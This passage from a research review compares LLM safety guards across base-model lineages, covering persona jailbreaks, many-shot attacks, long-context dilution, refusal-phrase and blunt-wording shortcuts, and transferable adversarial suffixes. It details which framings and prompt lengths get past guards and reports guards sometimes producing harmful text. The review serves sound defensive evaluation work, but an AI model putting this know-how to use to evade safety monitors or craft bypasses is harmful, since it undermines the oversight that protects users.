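Bassani and Sanchez think an attacker could plausibly find a suffix that defeats both a guard and its generator, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test safe requests with suffixes, so some of the lower miss rates could again reflect a guard's tendency to flag anything unusual.

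### Familiar prompts and new ones

If familiarity explains much of the resistance, guards should do worse on attacks that their makers could not have seen. Young tested this on nine guards from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Ai2, and on a community version of Llama Guard, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8%.

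The main comparison exaggerates the decline for some guards because the two sets have different proportions of safe and harmful prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are safe, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that labels nearly everything safe therefore scores fairly well on the public set and very badly on the new one, even if it handles harmful prompts the same way in both.

Young's published figures let us estimate how many harmful prompts each guard caught in each set. The estimates assume that each guard did as well on the 10 new safe prompts as on safe prompts overall. If that is wrong, the estimates for the new harmful prompts could be up to seven points too low.

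| Guard | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 83% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59% | 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 50% | 49% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 49% | 23% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 33% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 22% | 19% |

The three guards that did best on the public prompts dropped the most on the new ones, and they are built on three different bases, Qwen3, Mistral and Granite. Llama Guard 3 8B's published drop of 26 points almost disappears in this comparison. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, which has the same Llama 3.1 base as Llama Guard 3 8B, caught more than twice as many harmful public prompts, but the two did equally well on the new ones. NVIDIA's extra training may have mainly taught the guard to recognise known attacks,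 though with so few new prompts the match could be a coincidence.

Young suspects that makers trained their guards on the public prompts, but notes that the results can't prove it. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in that most present a request as academic research or corporate security work, and few are persona prompts. Some are arguably harmless, such as a bereaved customer asking for a late refund. Labelling that request safe isn't much of a failure for a guard meant to detect violent crime and self-harm.

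The public prompts are better evidence about personas, since 500 of them are jailbreaks that people shared online in 2022 and 2023. Young found 291 prompts that defeated at least seven of the ten guards, mostly role-play scenarios and requests framed as research. Four of the guards are based on Llama, two on Gemma and two on Granite, so any seven of them include at least three base families. If the guards had failed independently at their individual rates, about 140 of the harmful prompts would have defeated seven or more, but the actual number was about twice that.

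Some of this excess may come from the labels. Young's persona prompts came from the same online collection as Bassani and Sanchez's, but Llama Guard 3 8B caught 90% of the unsafe requests in Bassani and Sanchez's templates and only 22% of all the harmful prompts in Young's test. Bassani and Sanchez had filled each template with a plainly dangerous request. Young apparently used the prompts as people had posted them, and some probably set up a role without asking for anything harmful. Llama Guard has no category for jailbreak attempts, so it could correctly label such a prompt safe. Several guards with similar policies would then appear to share a weakness.

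Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Young found that some of these answers contained harmful material, including social engineering scripts and disinformation articles. Young counted the answers using an automatic search for long, conversational replies, and checked the search only on a sample.

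Young suggests that some prompts bring back the guard's earlier behaviour as a general assistant. If so, a persona prompt can work on a guard of any lineage much as it does on a generator, because nearly all guards start from general language models. An operator can limit the damage by blocking the request if the guard doesn't return a valid label, and by never showing the guard's output to users.

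### Tests of newer guards

Tests from 2026 cover more recent guards but rarely report results for persona prompts separately. The broadest is by Wu and colleagues, whose harmful prompts use ten attack strategies. In classifying prompts, guards with four different bases had nearly equal F1 scores: 86.0 for NVIDIA's Nemotron guard (Llama 3.1), 86.4 for WildGuard (Mistral), 87.0 for gpt-oss-safeguard (gpt-oss) and 88.4 for Qwen3Guard 8B (Qwen3). Llama Guard 3 8B, also built on Llama 3.1, scored only 73.1. Here too, two guards with the same base differed much more than the better guards of different lineages did.

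The safe prompts in this test were ordinary conversations without an attack wrapper, so a guard could score well by detecting the attack style, as MD-Judge seems to have done with the templates. Wu and colleagues also describe a case in which gpt-oss-safeguard missed crude sexual content because it classified the comic, fictional framing as harmless, so fictional framing can still cause at least some newer guards to miss harmful content.

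The public WildJailbreak set offers a better control because it includes 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, alongside 2,000 harmful ones. *CT0* (2026) reports that a fast classifier caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones at one threshold. At a lower threshold, it caught 95.5% and flagged 16.2%. The classifier clearly distinguished harmful jailbreak-style requests from harmless ones, which MD-Judge barely did with the older templates. The two tests use different prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

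A guard can also do well on WildJailbreak because it was trained on similar attacks. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) introduced ARBITER, which outperformed another recent guard, AprielGuard, on every reported WildJailbreak measure. ARBITER's developers treat WildJailbreak as out of domain because they trained the guard on a different dataset, WildGuardMix. But overlapping teams at Ai2 created both datasets, so their attacks may be similar.

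Mishra and colleagues come closest to testing whether a guard fails on the same disguised prompts as generators of other lineages. They scored reworded, persuasive and jailbreak-style prompts with Llama Guard 3 8B and compared the scores with refusals by 15 chat models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Ai2. Among prompts with the same harm label and a similar number of refusals from other models, each standard deviation increase in the guard's harm score was associated with odds of refusal about 1.9 times higher. So the guard tended to give lower harm scores to the prompts that a generator answered.

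The guard has no access to the generator's decision, so Mishra and colleagues attribute the link to some prompts provoking refusals more readily than others. They also cite Karne (2026), who found that guards and internal monitors flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne attributes both the refusals and the flags to explicit wording. If so, a persona prompt that makes its request less explicit should make the generator less likely to refuse it and the guard less likely to flag it, even if the two models are unrelated.

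## Do many-shot attacks work on guards?

Many-shot attacks get past some guards, but most guards tested so far catch most of them. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) reports the most direct test, in which five of six guards caught at least 75% of many-shot prompts and the sixth caught only 11%.

### How the examples affect a generator

Many-shot attacks rely on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training. A model that reads several English sentences, each followed by a French translation, will translate the next sentence. Similarly, a many-shot attack gives the model many harmful requests, each followed by a compliant answer, to get it to comply with the next request.

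In 2024 Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, showed how the effect grows with the number of examples. On several tasks the attack failed completely against Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The trend followed a power law:

average of −log P(harmful response) = C × n^(−α) + K

n is the number of examples, C sets the model's initial resistance, α sets how quickly it learns from the examples, and K is the resistance that remains however many examples are added. If C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0, the right-hand side is 2 with 16 examples, a probability of about 14%. With 64 examples it is 1, or about 37%.

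Safety training delayed the attack but didn't stop it, because it mostly raised the starting resistance and left α unchanged. In the example, doubling C to 16 means the attacker needs 256 examples instead of 64 to reach 37%.

Anil and colleagues found the same trend in Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and about 128 examples were enough to change the behaviour of all five. This comparison used questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, so it doesn't show that the five models were equally willing to give dangerous instructions.

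*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found a less regular pattern, in which attack success often rose, fell and rose again as prompts grew. Prompt length mattered more than content, and harmless examples could work as well as harmful ones.

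The results may differ partly because Anil and colleagues tracked the probability of particular harmful responses, while Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks. Safety training may also explain part of the difference. Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones, but afterwards the order reversed. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, which may have taught it to resist the familiar version that uses harmful examples.

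### Why lineage should matter little

Unlike an adversarial suffix, a many-shot prompt doesn't have to be tuned to any model. It uses an ability that all large language models share, so similarity between two models' internal representations should matter less than it does for suffixes. The dialogue format, which differs between model families, also seems to matter less. When Anil and colleagues changed it, the starting resistance changed but α did not.

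This argument is about which models are vulnerable, and it doesn't imply that they are all equally vulnerable. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples. Most guards are much smaller than the generators they protect, so they may be less vulnerable.

It is also unclear how the examples would affect a guard. They show an assistant answering requests, so a guard that follows the pattern might write an answer instead of a label. But the prompt contains hundreds of harmful examples, any of which could be enough for the guard to flag it.

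A guard may also be unable to read the whole prompt. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 takes 512 tokens at a time and Llama Guard 2 takes about 8,000, but Anil and colleagues used prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025), in *AprielGuard*, split long inputs into overlapping pieces for Prompt Guard 2. They left Llama Guard 2 out of a test with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.

If the software cuts off the end of a many-shot prompt, the guard doesn't receive the real request, but it can still flag the harmful examples that remain. Truncation is more dangerous when the examples are harmless, because the request may be the only harmful part.

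### The original defence was not a guard

Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports success with methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt", one of which cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The paper shows that the researchers got this reduction by putting a warning before and after the prompt, telling Claude 2.0 that it might be about to be tricked. This is not a result for a guard, because no classifier blocked any prompts.

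The test used prompts with 205 examples and requests related to deception. Another defence, which added examples of refusals, lowered the attack's success rate only to 54%. Anil and colleagues had not yet measured whether the warning made the model less useful. The result shows that a defence can make a generator more resistant, but it is not evidence about guards.

### Six guards on the same many-shot prompts

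Chen, Wu and Hu tested three guards built on Llama and three built on Qwen. They gave each guard 320 many-shot prompts, which were based on 80 harmful requests and averaged about 26,000 words. In a separate test, they hid a short harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text. The table gives the percentage each guard caught.

| Guard | Base | Many-shot prompts | Passage hidden in 256 words | Passage hidden in 32,768 words |
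|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 | 75 | 66 | 15 |
| Nemotron guard, version 2 | Llama 3.1 | 76 | 64 | 25 |
| Nemotron guard, version 3 | Llama 3.1 | 81 | 78 | 17 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Qwen2.5 | 99.7 | 92 | 50 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Qwen3 | 100 | 88 | 33 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Qwen3 | 11 | 83 | 32 |

The best and worst guards on the many-shot prompts share a base model, Qwen3 8B. The worst, YuFeng-XGuard, failed mostly because it gave no valid label for 88% of the prompts. Chen and colleagues counted these responses as misses and attributed them to the examples hijacking the guard's output.

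Given 320 whole prompts, YuFeng-XGuard flagged 34, labelled 4 safe and gave no valid label for the other 282. An operator who blocked both the flagged prompts and those without a valid label would therefore have stopped all but 4. This rule might also block legitimate prompts that contain many examples, but the researchers didn't test this.

With that rule, all three Qwen guards would have stopped about 99% or more, compared with 75% to 81% for the Llama guards as scored. The base model could explain the difference, but the guards' training also differed. Some of the Llama guards' misses may also have been invalid labels. In the hidden-passage test, version 3 of the Nemotron guard gave no valid label for 36% of the longest texts.

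A Qwen guard would have the same advantage when protecting a Qwen generator, so even if Qwen is a better base for reading long prompts, that isn't a reason to choose an unrelated guard. The study didn't record any generator's answers, so it can't show whether the guards missed the same prompts that jailbroke a generator. As of December 2026, no published test appears to have measured this for many-shot prompts.

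The test also included no safe many-shot prompts, so a guard could have scored 100% by flagging anything long. Qwen3Guard probably wasn't doing this, since it passed 95% of the safe items in the longest Wikipedia texts. PolyGuard passed 78% of them.

### Long prompts could make both models fail

On average, the six guards caught 93% of the shortest many-shot prompts and 39% of the longest. If longer prompts also work better on the generator, the guard and the generator will tend to fail on the same prompts, whatever their lineages.

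Suppose that half of an attacker's prompts are short and half are long, and that the short ones breach the generator 10% of the time and the long ones 60% (both rates are invented). The guards' average miss rates were about 7% for short prompts and 61% for long ones. If the generator and guard fail independently at each length, about 18.5% of all prompts get past both, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates would predict 11.8%. The guard misses 53% of the prompts that breach the generator, compared with 34% of all prompts.

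This overlap depends on the generator becoming more vulnerable as prompts get longer, which Kim and colleagues didn't find at every length. The guards' averages also include YuFeng-XGuard's invalid labels.

### Why guards miss harm in long texts

The full hidden-passage test covered 13 guards, two of them in both strict and loose settings. On average, the guards caught 76% of harmful passages in 256-word texts but only 25% in 32,768-word texts. When the researchers filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage, the rate fell much less, from 85% to 68%. The drop was therefore mainly due to the harmful passage making up a smaller share of the longer texts.

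Chen and colleagues traced this problem inside the six guards in the table. Attention determines how much each part of a text affects a language model's output. When choosing a label, the guards gave the harmful passage 3 to 5 times less attention in the longest texts than in the shortest. Their preference for "unsafe" over "safe" also weakened. This happened in both the Llama and Qwen guards.

Dilution should matter less in a typical many-shot prompt because most of its text is harmful. That may be why the guards did better on these prompts than on the longest Wikipedia texts. A prompt full of harmless examples would be closer to the Wikipedia test, with a single harmful request in a long harmless text.

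The request comes at the end of a many-shot prompt. When the passage was at the very end of a prompt, the average share caught still fell from 55% at about 16,000 words to 31% at about 32,000, the greatest length tested. Truncation or invalid labels could explain some of this drop.

A guard's base model doesn't determine how well it handles long texts. GuardReasoner and Llama Guard 3 are both built on Llama 3.1 8B, but GuardReasoner caught 45% of the passages in the longest texts, compared with 15% for Llama Guard 3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was the most robust, with its detection rate falling only from 84% to 69% as texts got longer. The rate for WildGuard, which is built on Mistral, fell from 86% to almost zero.

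These results also affect research that uses guards as graders. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), Llama Guard 4 graded replies in conversations of up to 101 messages, and generators from several developers gave fewer safe replies as a hostile user persisted. In the hidden-passage test, Llama Guard 4 caught 56% of harmful passages in the shortest texts and 7% in the longest. If it was given the whole conversation each time, safety could have declined more steeply than reported.

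### Checking a prompt in pieces

A simple remedy is to split a long prompt into pieces, run the guard on each, and block the prompt if the guard flags any piece. With this method, all six guards, including YuFeng-XGuard, caught every many-shot prompt. Llama Guard 3's catch rate rose from 75% to 100%, and switching to another guard in the test could not have raised it more.

Splitting the text into pieces causes more false alarms, because each piece gives the guard another chance to flag something harmless. On the hidden-passage test, the average false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 29%, even though the researchers chose piece sizes to suit the length of the text. With the smallest pieces, of 64 words, the guards flagged 75% of the longest safe texts. Splitting also roughly tripled the amount of text the guards had to process for the longest texts. It may not help when each piece of a conversation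 looks harmless by itself.

### Retrieved documents and conversations

Harmless additions can change a guard's verdict even when the prompt isn't very long. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software adds relevant documents to a user's request. The researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, along with two general gpt-oss models instructed to act as guards.

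The passages changed about 11% of verdicts on requests and 8% of verdicts on responses. On average, 72% of the changes on requests were from right to wrong. A single passage caused most of the effect. On requests, Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often (24%), and both gpt-oss models were more stable than any Llama Guard. On responses, Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three Llama Guards, and the smaller gpt-oss model was the least stable of all five models. A builder therefore can't assume that the better lineage for checking requests is also better for checking responses.

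Guards do even worse on records of AI agents at work. Kasundra and colleagues tested guards on simulated records of up to 32,000 tokens, which included tool use and attacks at various stages. Llama Guard 3 caught 23% of the unsafe records, Granite Guardian 3.3 8B caught 28%, and Qwen3Guard 8B caught 25% in its strict setting. On ordinary safety benchmarks, the same guards caught 68%, 90% and 94%, respectively. The three lineages did about equally badly on the agent records, though the test didn't separate the effect of length from that of the unfamiliar format. Kasundra and colleagues' own guard, AprielGuard, caught 77%, but they had trained it on agent records and built the test themselves.

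Two small guards differed sharply on conversations where a user gradually works towards a harmful request. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested them on 750 such conversations written by people and 222 harmless ones, all with three user messages. Qwen3Guard 0.6B gave a harmful conversation a higher risk score than a harmless one 99.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for Llama Guard 3 1B. Both were nearly perfect on artificial conversations.

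Part of the gap could come from the harmless conversations, which the researchers took from a different collection. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) shows how much that choice can matter, though it tested a gradient-based detector rather than a guard. The detector's equivalent score fell from 98% to 76% when real harmless conversations replaced artificial ones. At a threshold set on the artificial conversations, it flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

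## Why do guards from different lineages share weaknesses?

Guards with unrelated base models can share weaknesses because they learned the same misleading patterns from their safety data. Researchers have found two such patterns in guards descended from Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and one of them also appears in generators. Labels written by the same large models, similar pretraining text and similar training against attacks are also suspected causes, but the evidence for them is less direct.

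Shared training data is an obvious possible cause. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that in a textbook ensemble, the members' errors are correlated because they learned from overlapping samples. The choice of requests or the grading can also make models seem to fail together, so a claim of shared weakness is more convincing if researchers can trace the weakness to training data or change it inside the model.

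### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

A shortcut is a pattern that usually accompanies the right label in training data but doesn't determine it. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines two guard training sets for shortcuts. In WildGuardMix, the training set for WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the training set for GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

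The imbalance arises because developers typically get harmless answers from safety-trained models, which mostly refuse harmful prompts, and harmful answers from models without safety training. A guard can do well on such data by learning that a refusal phrase means the answer is safe. But an answer can contain a refusal phrase and still give harmful instructions.

Feng and colleagues tested for the shortcut by inserting a refusal sentence into harmful answers and leaving the rest unchanged. They counted a failure if the guard had flagged the original answer and at least one of three refusal sentences changed its verdict to safe. With the sentence at the start, WildGuard failed on 37.7% of 282 harmful answers. Three neutral sentences changed its verdict on only 0.7%, so the extra text alone wasn't responsible.

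The table shows the percentage failure rates of seven guards before and after a repair. The last two columns show each guard's highest rate across two test sets and three positions for the sentence.

| Guard | Base family | Sentence at start, before | Sentence at start, after | Highest rate, before | Highest rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | Mistral | 37.7 | 2.9 | 59.4 | 5.8 |
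| GuardReasoner 1B | Llama | 21.7 | 11.7 | 30.1 | 16.5 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Llama | 16.0 | 8.5 | 21.2 | 8.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama | 18.1 | 0.4 | 39.1 | 3.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama | 6.4 | 0.4 | 23.9 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen | 8.9 | 0.4 | 16.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have unrelated base models, yet both have the shortcut. Their makers don't disclose how often refusals are labeled safe in the training data, so the cause is inferred for these two guards. The inference is plausible for Llama Guard 3, since Meta used Llama models to write many of the answers in its training data, and safety-trained models tend to refuse harmful prompts. The weakness is worse in Llama Guard 3, whose 8B model failed on up to 24% of answers, while Qwen3Guard 8B never failed on more than 6%.

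Guards built on the same base model also differed. GuardReasoner 8B, Llama Guard 3 8B and version 2 of NVIDIA's Nemotron guard all descend from Llama 3.1 8B. When answers began with the refusal sentence, GuardReasoner failed on 16.0% of them, Llama Guard on 6.4% and NVIDIA's guard on 5.6%. NVIDIA's guard was trained on Aegis2, a dataset whose developers added 5,200 safe answers written by Gemma 2 27B. Besides refusing, these answers offer other help, explain the danger or redirect the conversation. Neutral sentences changed this guard's verdict 5.3% of the time, almost as often as refusal sentences did, so it seems to have little or none of the shortcut.

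This shortcut probably doesn't help a typical suffix attack get past a response-side guard, since GCG optimizes for an answer that doesn't start with a refusal. The danger is greater when a generator starts to refuse and then complies.

Feng and colleagues repaired the guards without retraining them. They took 300 cases in which a refusal sentence had changed a verdict, identified the parts of each network associated with the change, and switched off those parts, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they examined. The average failure rate with the refusal sentence at the start fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the average F1 score on unmodified answers fell only from 75.3 to 75.0. The guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before.

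### Blunt wording as a sign of harm

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found a shortcut that guards share with generators. Karne prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each of 647 harmful requests, keeping the aim the same. Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones.

Softer wording turned a refusal into an answer for 344 requests. For 86% of these, two graders both rated at least one answer harmful when judging it against the original request, so the rewording had not simply made the requests harmless.

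Karne set each guard to flag 1% of ordinary chat messages and tested them all on the same requests. The table's figures are percentages.

| Guard | Base | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect requests missed, among those Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 | 94 | 15 | 96 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3 | 99 | 40 | 74 |
| WildGuard | Mistral | 99 | 54 | 53 |
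| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | gpt-oss | 76 | 59 | 45 |

None of these guards descends from Gemma, so the last column gives conditional miss rates for unrelated guards. Across all three wordings, Qwen3Guard missed about 24% of the requests but about 65% of those that Gemma answered. The misses overlapped even though nobody had optimised the wordings against either model. Karne repeated the experiment with Qwen3 32B as the generator and found the same pattern.

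A second guard helped less than the different lineages might suggest. Karne compared seven monitors: the four guards and three detectors that read Gemma's activations. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The best pair let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But that pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary messages, and when Karne allowed gpt-oss-safeguard the same false-alarm rate, it let through 116 requests on its own. Most of the pair's apparent benefit therefore came from flagging more messages.

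An experiment inside Qwen3Guard suggests that the guards missed the indirect requests because of their wording rather than because they were ambiguous. Karne calculated the average difference between the guard's activations on blunt and indirect versions of requests, then added it to the guard's activations on the indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The guard then flagged all of them, up from 26%, although the text was the same. A difference calculated from harmless requests worked nearly as well, so the guard was evidently treating bluntness itself as evidence of harm.

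Public safety datasets are a likely source of this shortcut. Young describes the public prompts in that study as explicitly harmful and easy to match by pattern, unlike the new ones. Guards trained on similar prompts could learn to rely on blunt wording, whatever their base model. That reliance could also explain part of the fall in Qwen3Guard's results on Young's new prompts, even if Alibaba never trained the guard on the public ones.

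Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three versions of each harmful request, labeling each one "unsafe". On held-out requests that Gemma answered, the guard's catch rate rose from 24% to 98%. Training on the same requests without the extra wordings raised it only to 42%. The new guard flagged too many harmless requests, so Karne added harmless examples with matching changes in wording and trained it further to limit false alarms. The final version still caught 89%.

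Karne also tried adding safe requests that look dangerous, a common remedy for false alarms. These examples taught the guard to discount indirect wording and erased its gains on other benchmarks. A dataset meant to correct one shortcut can therefore create another, and if several guard makers adopt it, their guards could share the same weakness.

### How suffixes exploit shared features

Adversarial suffixes may exploit such shortcuts too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examined how GCG suffixes fool four classifiers from the BERT family. BERT models are older and usually much smaller language models that read text but aren't designed to write it.

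The researchers used patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input. If the replacement changes the verdict, that part of the network helped cause the original verdict. In all four classifiers, the misleading signal formed in the early layers, in the parts that process each token separately, and was at first present only at the suffix's own tokens. Attention then carried it to the rest of the text, so the suffix could affect how the classifier represented the request.

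Suffixes from independent searches activated the same small set of neurons in the BERT classifiers. The researchers worked out what kinds of text these neurons respond to, then used this to write readable examples that also misled NVIDIA's NemoGuard models, which are about ten times larger. NemoGuard 8B is based on Llama 3.1, so it shares no weights with the BERT classifiers.

This result shows that a suffix is distinct from the feature that makes it work. A string of odd tokens may be tuned to one network, but other networks can respond to the same feature. A guard with a different tokenizer or base model might therefore resist the original string but not readable text with the same feature. The misleading features could come from similar safety data, but patching can't confirm this because it identifies the parts of the network involved, not the training examples that produced the features.

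### Labels from the same models

Guards may also inherit mistakes from the large models that label their training data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, although their tasks didn't involve guards. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on correct labels.

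The model trained on the labeller's answers got 72% of the test questions right that the labeller got wrong but the correctly trained model got right, so it repeated at most 28% of these mistakes. It could also learn useful knowledge from the labeller. It was right on 42% of the questions that the labeller got right but the correctly trained model got wrong.

Training a model on another model's labels doesn't make it a copy of that model. But Goel and colleagues used labellers that were smaller than the models trained on their labels. Guards are often smaller than the models that label their training data, so they might copy more of the labellers' mistakes.

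The labeller may also favour answers from models like itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If the same bias affects safety labels, a guard could learn to pass harmful answers from generators that resemble its labeller. That is still a guess, because the experiment tested judgements of correctness rather than safety.

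### Capable models share more mistakes

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes on ordinary questions, and more capable models do so more. Goel and colleagues measured this with CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. For multiple-choice questions, the formula is:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. For each question, this probability is Σ p₁(o)p₂(o), summed over all options, where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the models assign to option o.

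Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and let k be the number of options:

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1 / (k − 1)

The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike.

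CAPA also applies to the earlier example, in which a generator failed on 30% of prompts, a guard failed on 20%, and both failed on 15.2%. With two outcomes, k is 2, and chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62. The models both succeeded or both failed on 80.4% of prompts, so CAPA is (0.804 − 0.62) / 0.38, or about 0.48, which is close to the example's phi of 0.5.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare the mistakes of 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty didn't explain much of the trend.

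*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure. It counted how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard with 349 models, this happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. On another with 71 models, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

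Their statistical model estimates the effects of both lineage and accuracy. On the larger leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different makers and architectures would agree on about 40% of their shared errors. Sharing a maker adds about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture adds about 8. Most of the agreement above chance therefore remains when the models are unrelated. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a maker adds only 2 points, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation adds about 13.

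Later work on other tasks also found substantial overlap. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. Their results had an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families. The researchers estimated that the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

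These are ordinary errors on unaltered questions, not failures under attack, so we can't use them to predict whether a suffix will transfer. They do make it less plausible that two models are independent just because different companies made them. Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, two models that both find the right answer appear to share a mistake, and this would happen more often as models improve.

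There is only weak evidence for the natural explanation that guards share weaknesses because they were pretrained on similar text. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that later training contributes. Different pretraining text also made little difference to the jailbreak weaknesses of the small generators that Chang and colleagues studied, though that may not hold for much larger commercial models.

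### Robustness training can align weak points

Training guards on known attacks could also leave the same weaknesses in each of them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in image models. The researchers didn't test text guards, and they excluded systems that only detect attacks because they didn't expect robustness training to have the same effect on those systems.

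Their clearest test used image classifiers with four different architectures. Some had ordinary training, while others had also learned to classify images altered to fool them. The researchers made small changes to images so that one classifier would misclassify them, then tested the other classifiers on the altered images.

Images made to fool ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, always succeeded against it but fooled the other three ordinary classifiers only 2.8% of the time on average. Between the four robust classifiers, the average was 5.8%. That is still low, but robust classifiers are hard to fool even directly, with success rates of 14% to 42%. Transferred images succeeded 10% to 32% as often as images made for the target itself.

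Architecture mattered less than training in this experiment. Images made to fool the ordinary ResNet-50 worked on its robust version only 0.4% of the time, and images made to fool the robust version worked on the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues also mapped which pixels each classifier was most sensitive to. The maps of robust classifiers resembled one another across architectures, while those of ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common.

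The same study reports a much higher average success rate, 80.4%, in its tests on purifiers, which are programs that clean an image before a classifier reads it. The researchers changed the purifier but kept the same classifier behind it, so every system shared the component that the attack ultimately had to fool. They argue that sharing a classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, since images made for simple blurring filters succeeded at most 16% of the time against four of the five strongest purifiers. The classifier results are still a better guide to how attacks transfer between two entirely separate models.

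### Image attacks that failed on other guards

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between four guards that check images together with text. The researchers altered safe images so that a guard would flag them. The altered images worked 76% to 86% of the time on the guard they were made for, but only 0.7% to 3.7% on any other. The researchers attribute the gap to the guards' different vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for the language model, because a change tuned to one encoder has little effect on another.

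Two of the four guards, LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, come from the same project and probably share safety data. Transfer between them was still below 4%, so similar training data wasn't enough to make this kind of attack transfer. But the attack caused false alarms, and altered images that make a guard miss harmful content might transfer differently. The result also might not hold for text guards, which have no vision encoders and all receive the same words, though they may tokenize them differently.

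The two image studies are compatible. Shi and colleagues found transfer rates close to those Wang and colleagues found for ordinary classifiers, whose weak points had little in common. Robustness training made transfer more likely, even between different architectures. If text guards behave the same way, a guard from an unrelated lineage may offer less protection as more developers train on the same published attacks.

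Existing tests of text guards can't settle why guards from different lineages share weaknesses. Most of Bassani and Sanchez's reworded nested-fiction prompts got past all four guards built on different base models, but the makers of only two had reported training them on attacks. So training against the same attacks can't be the whole reason for that overlap.

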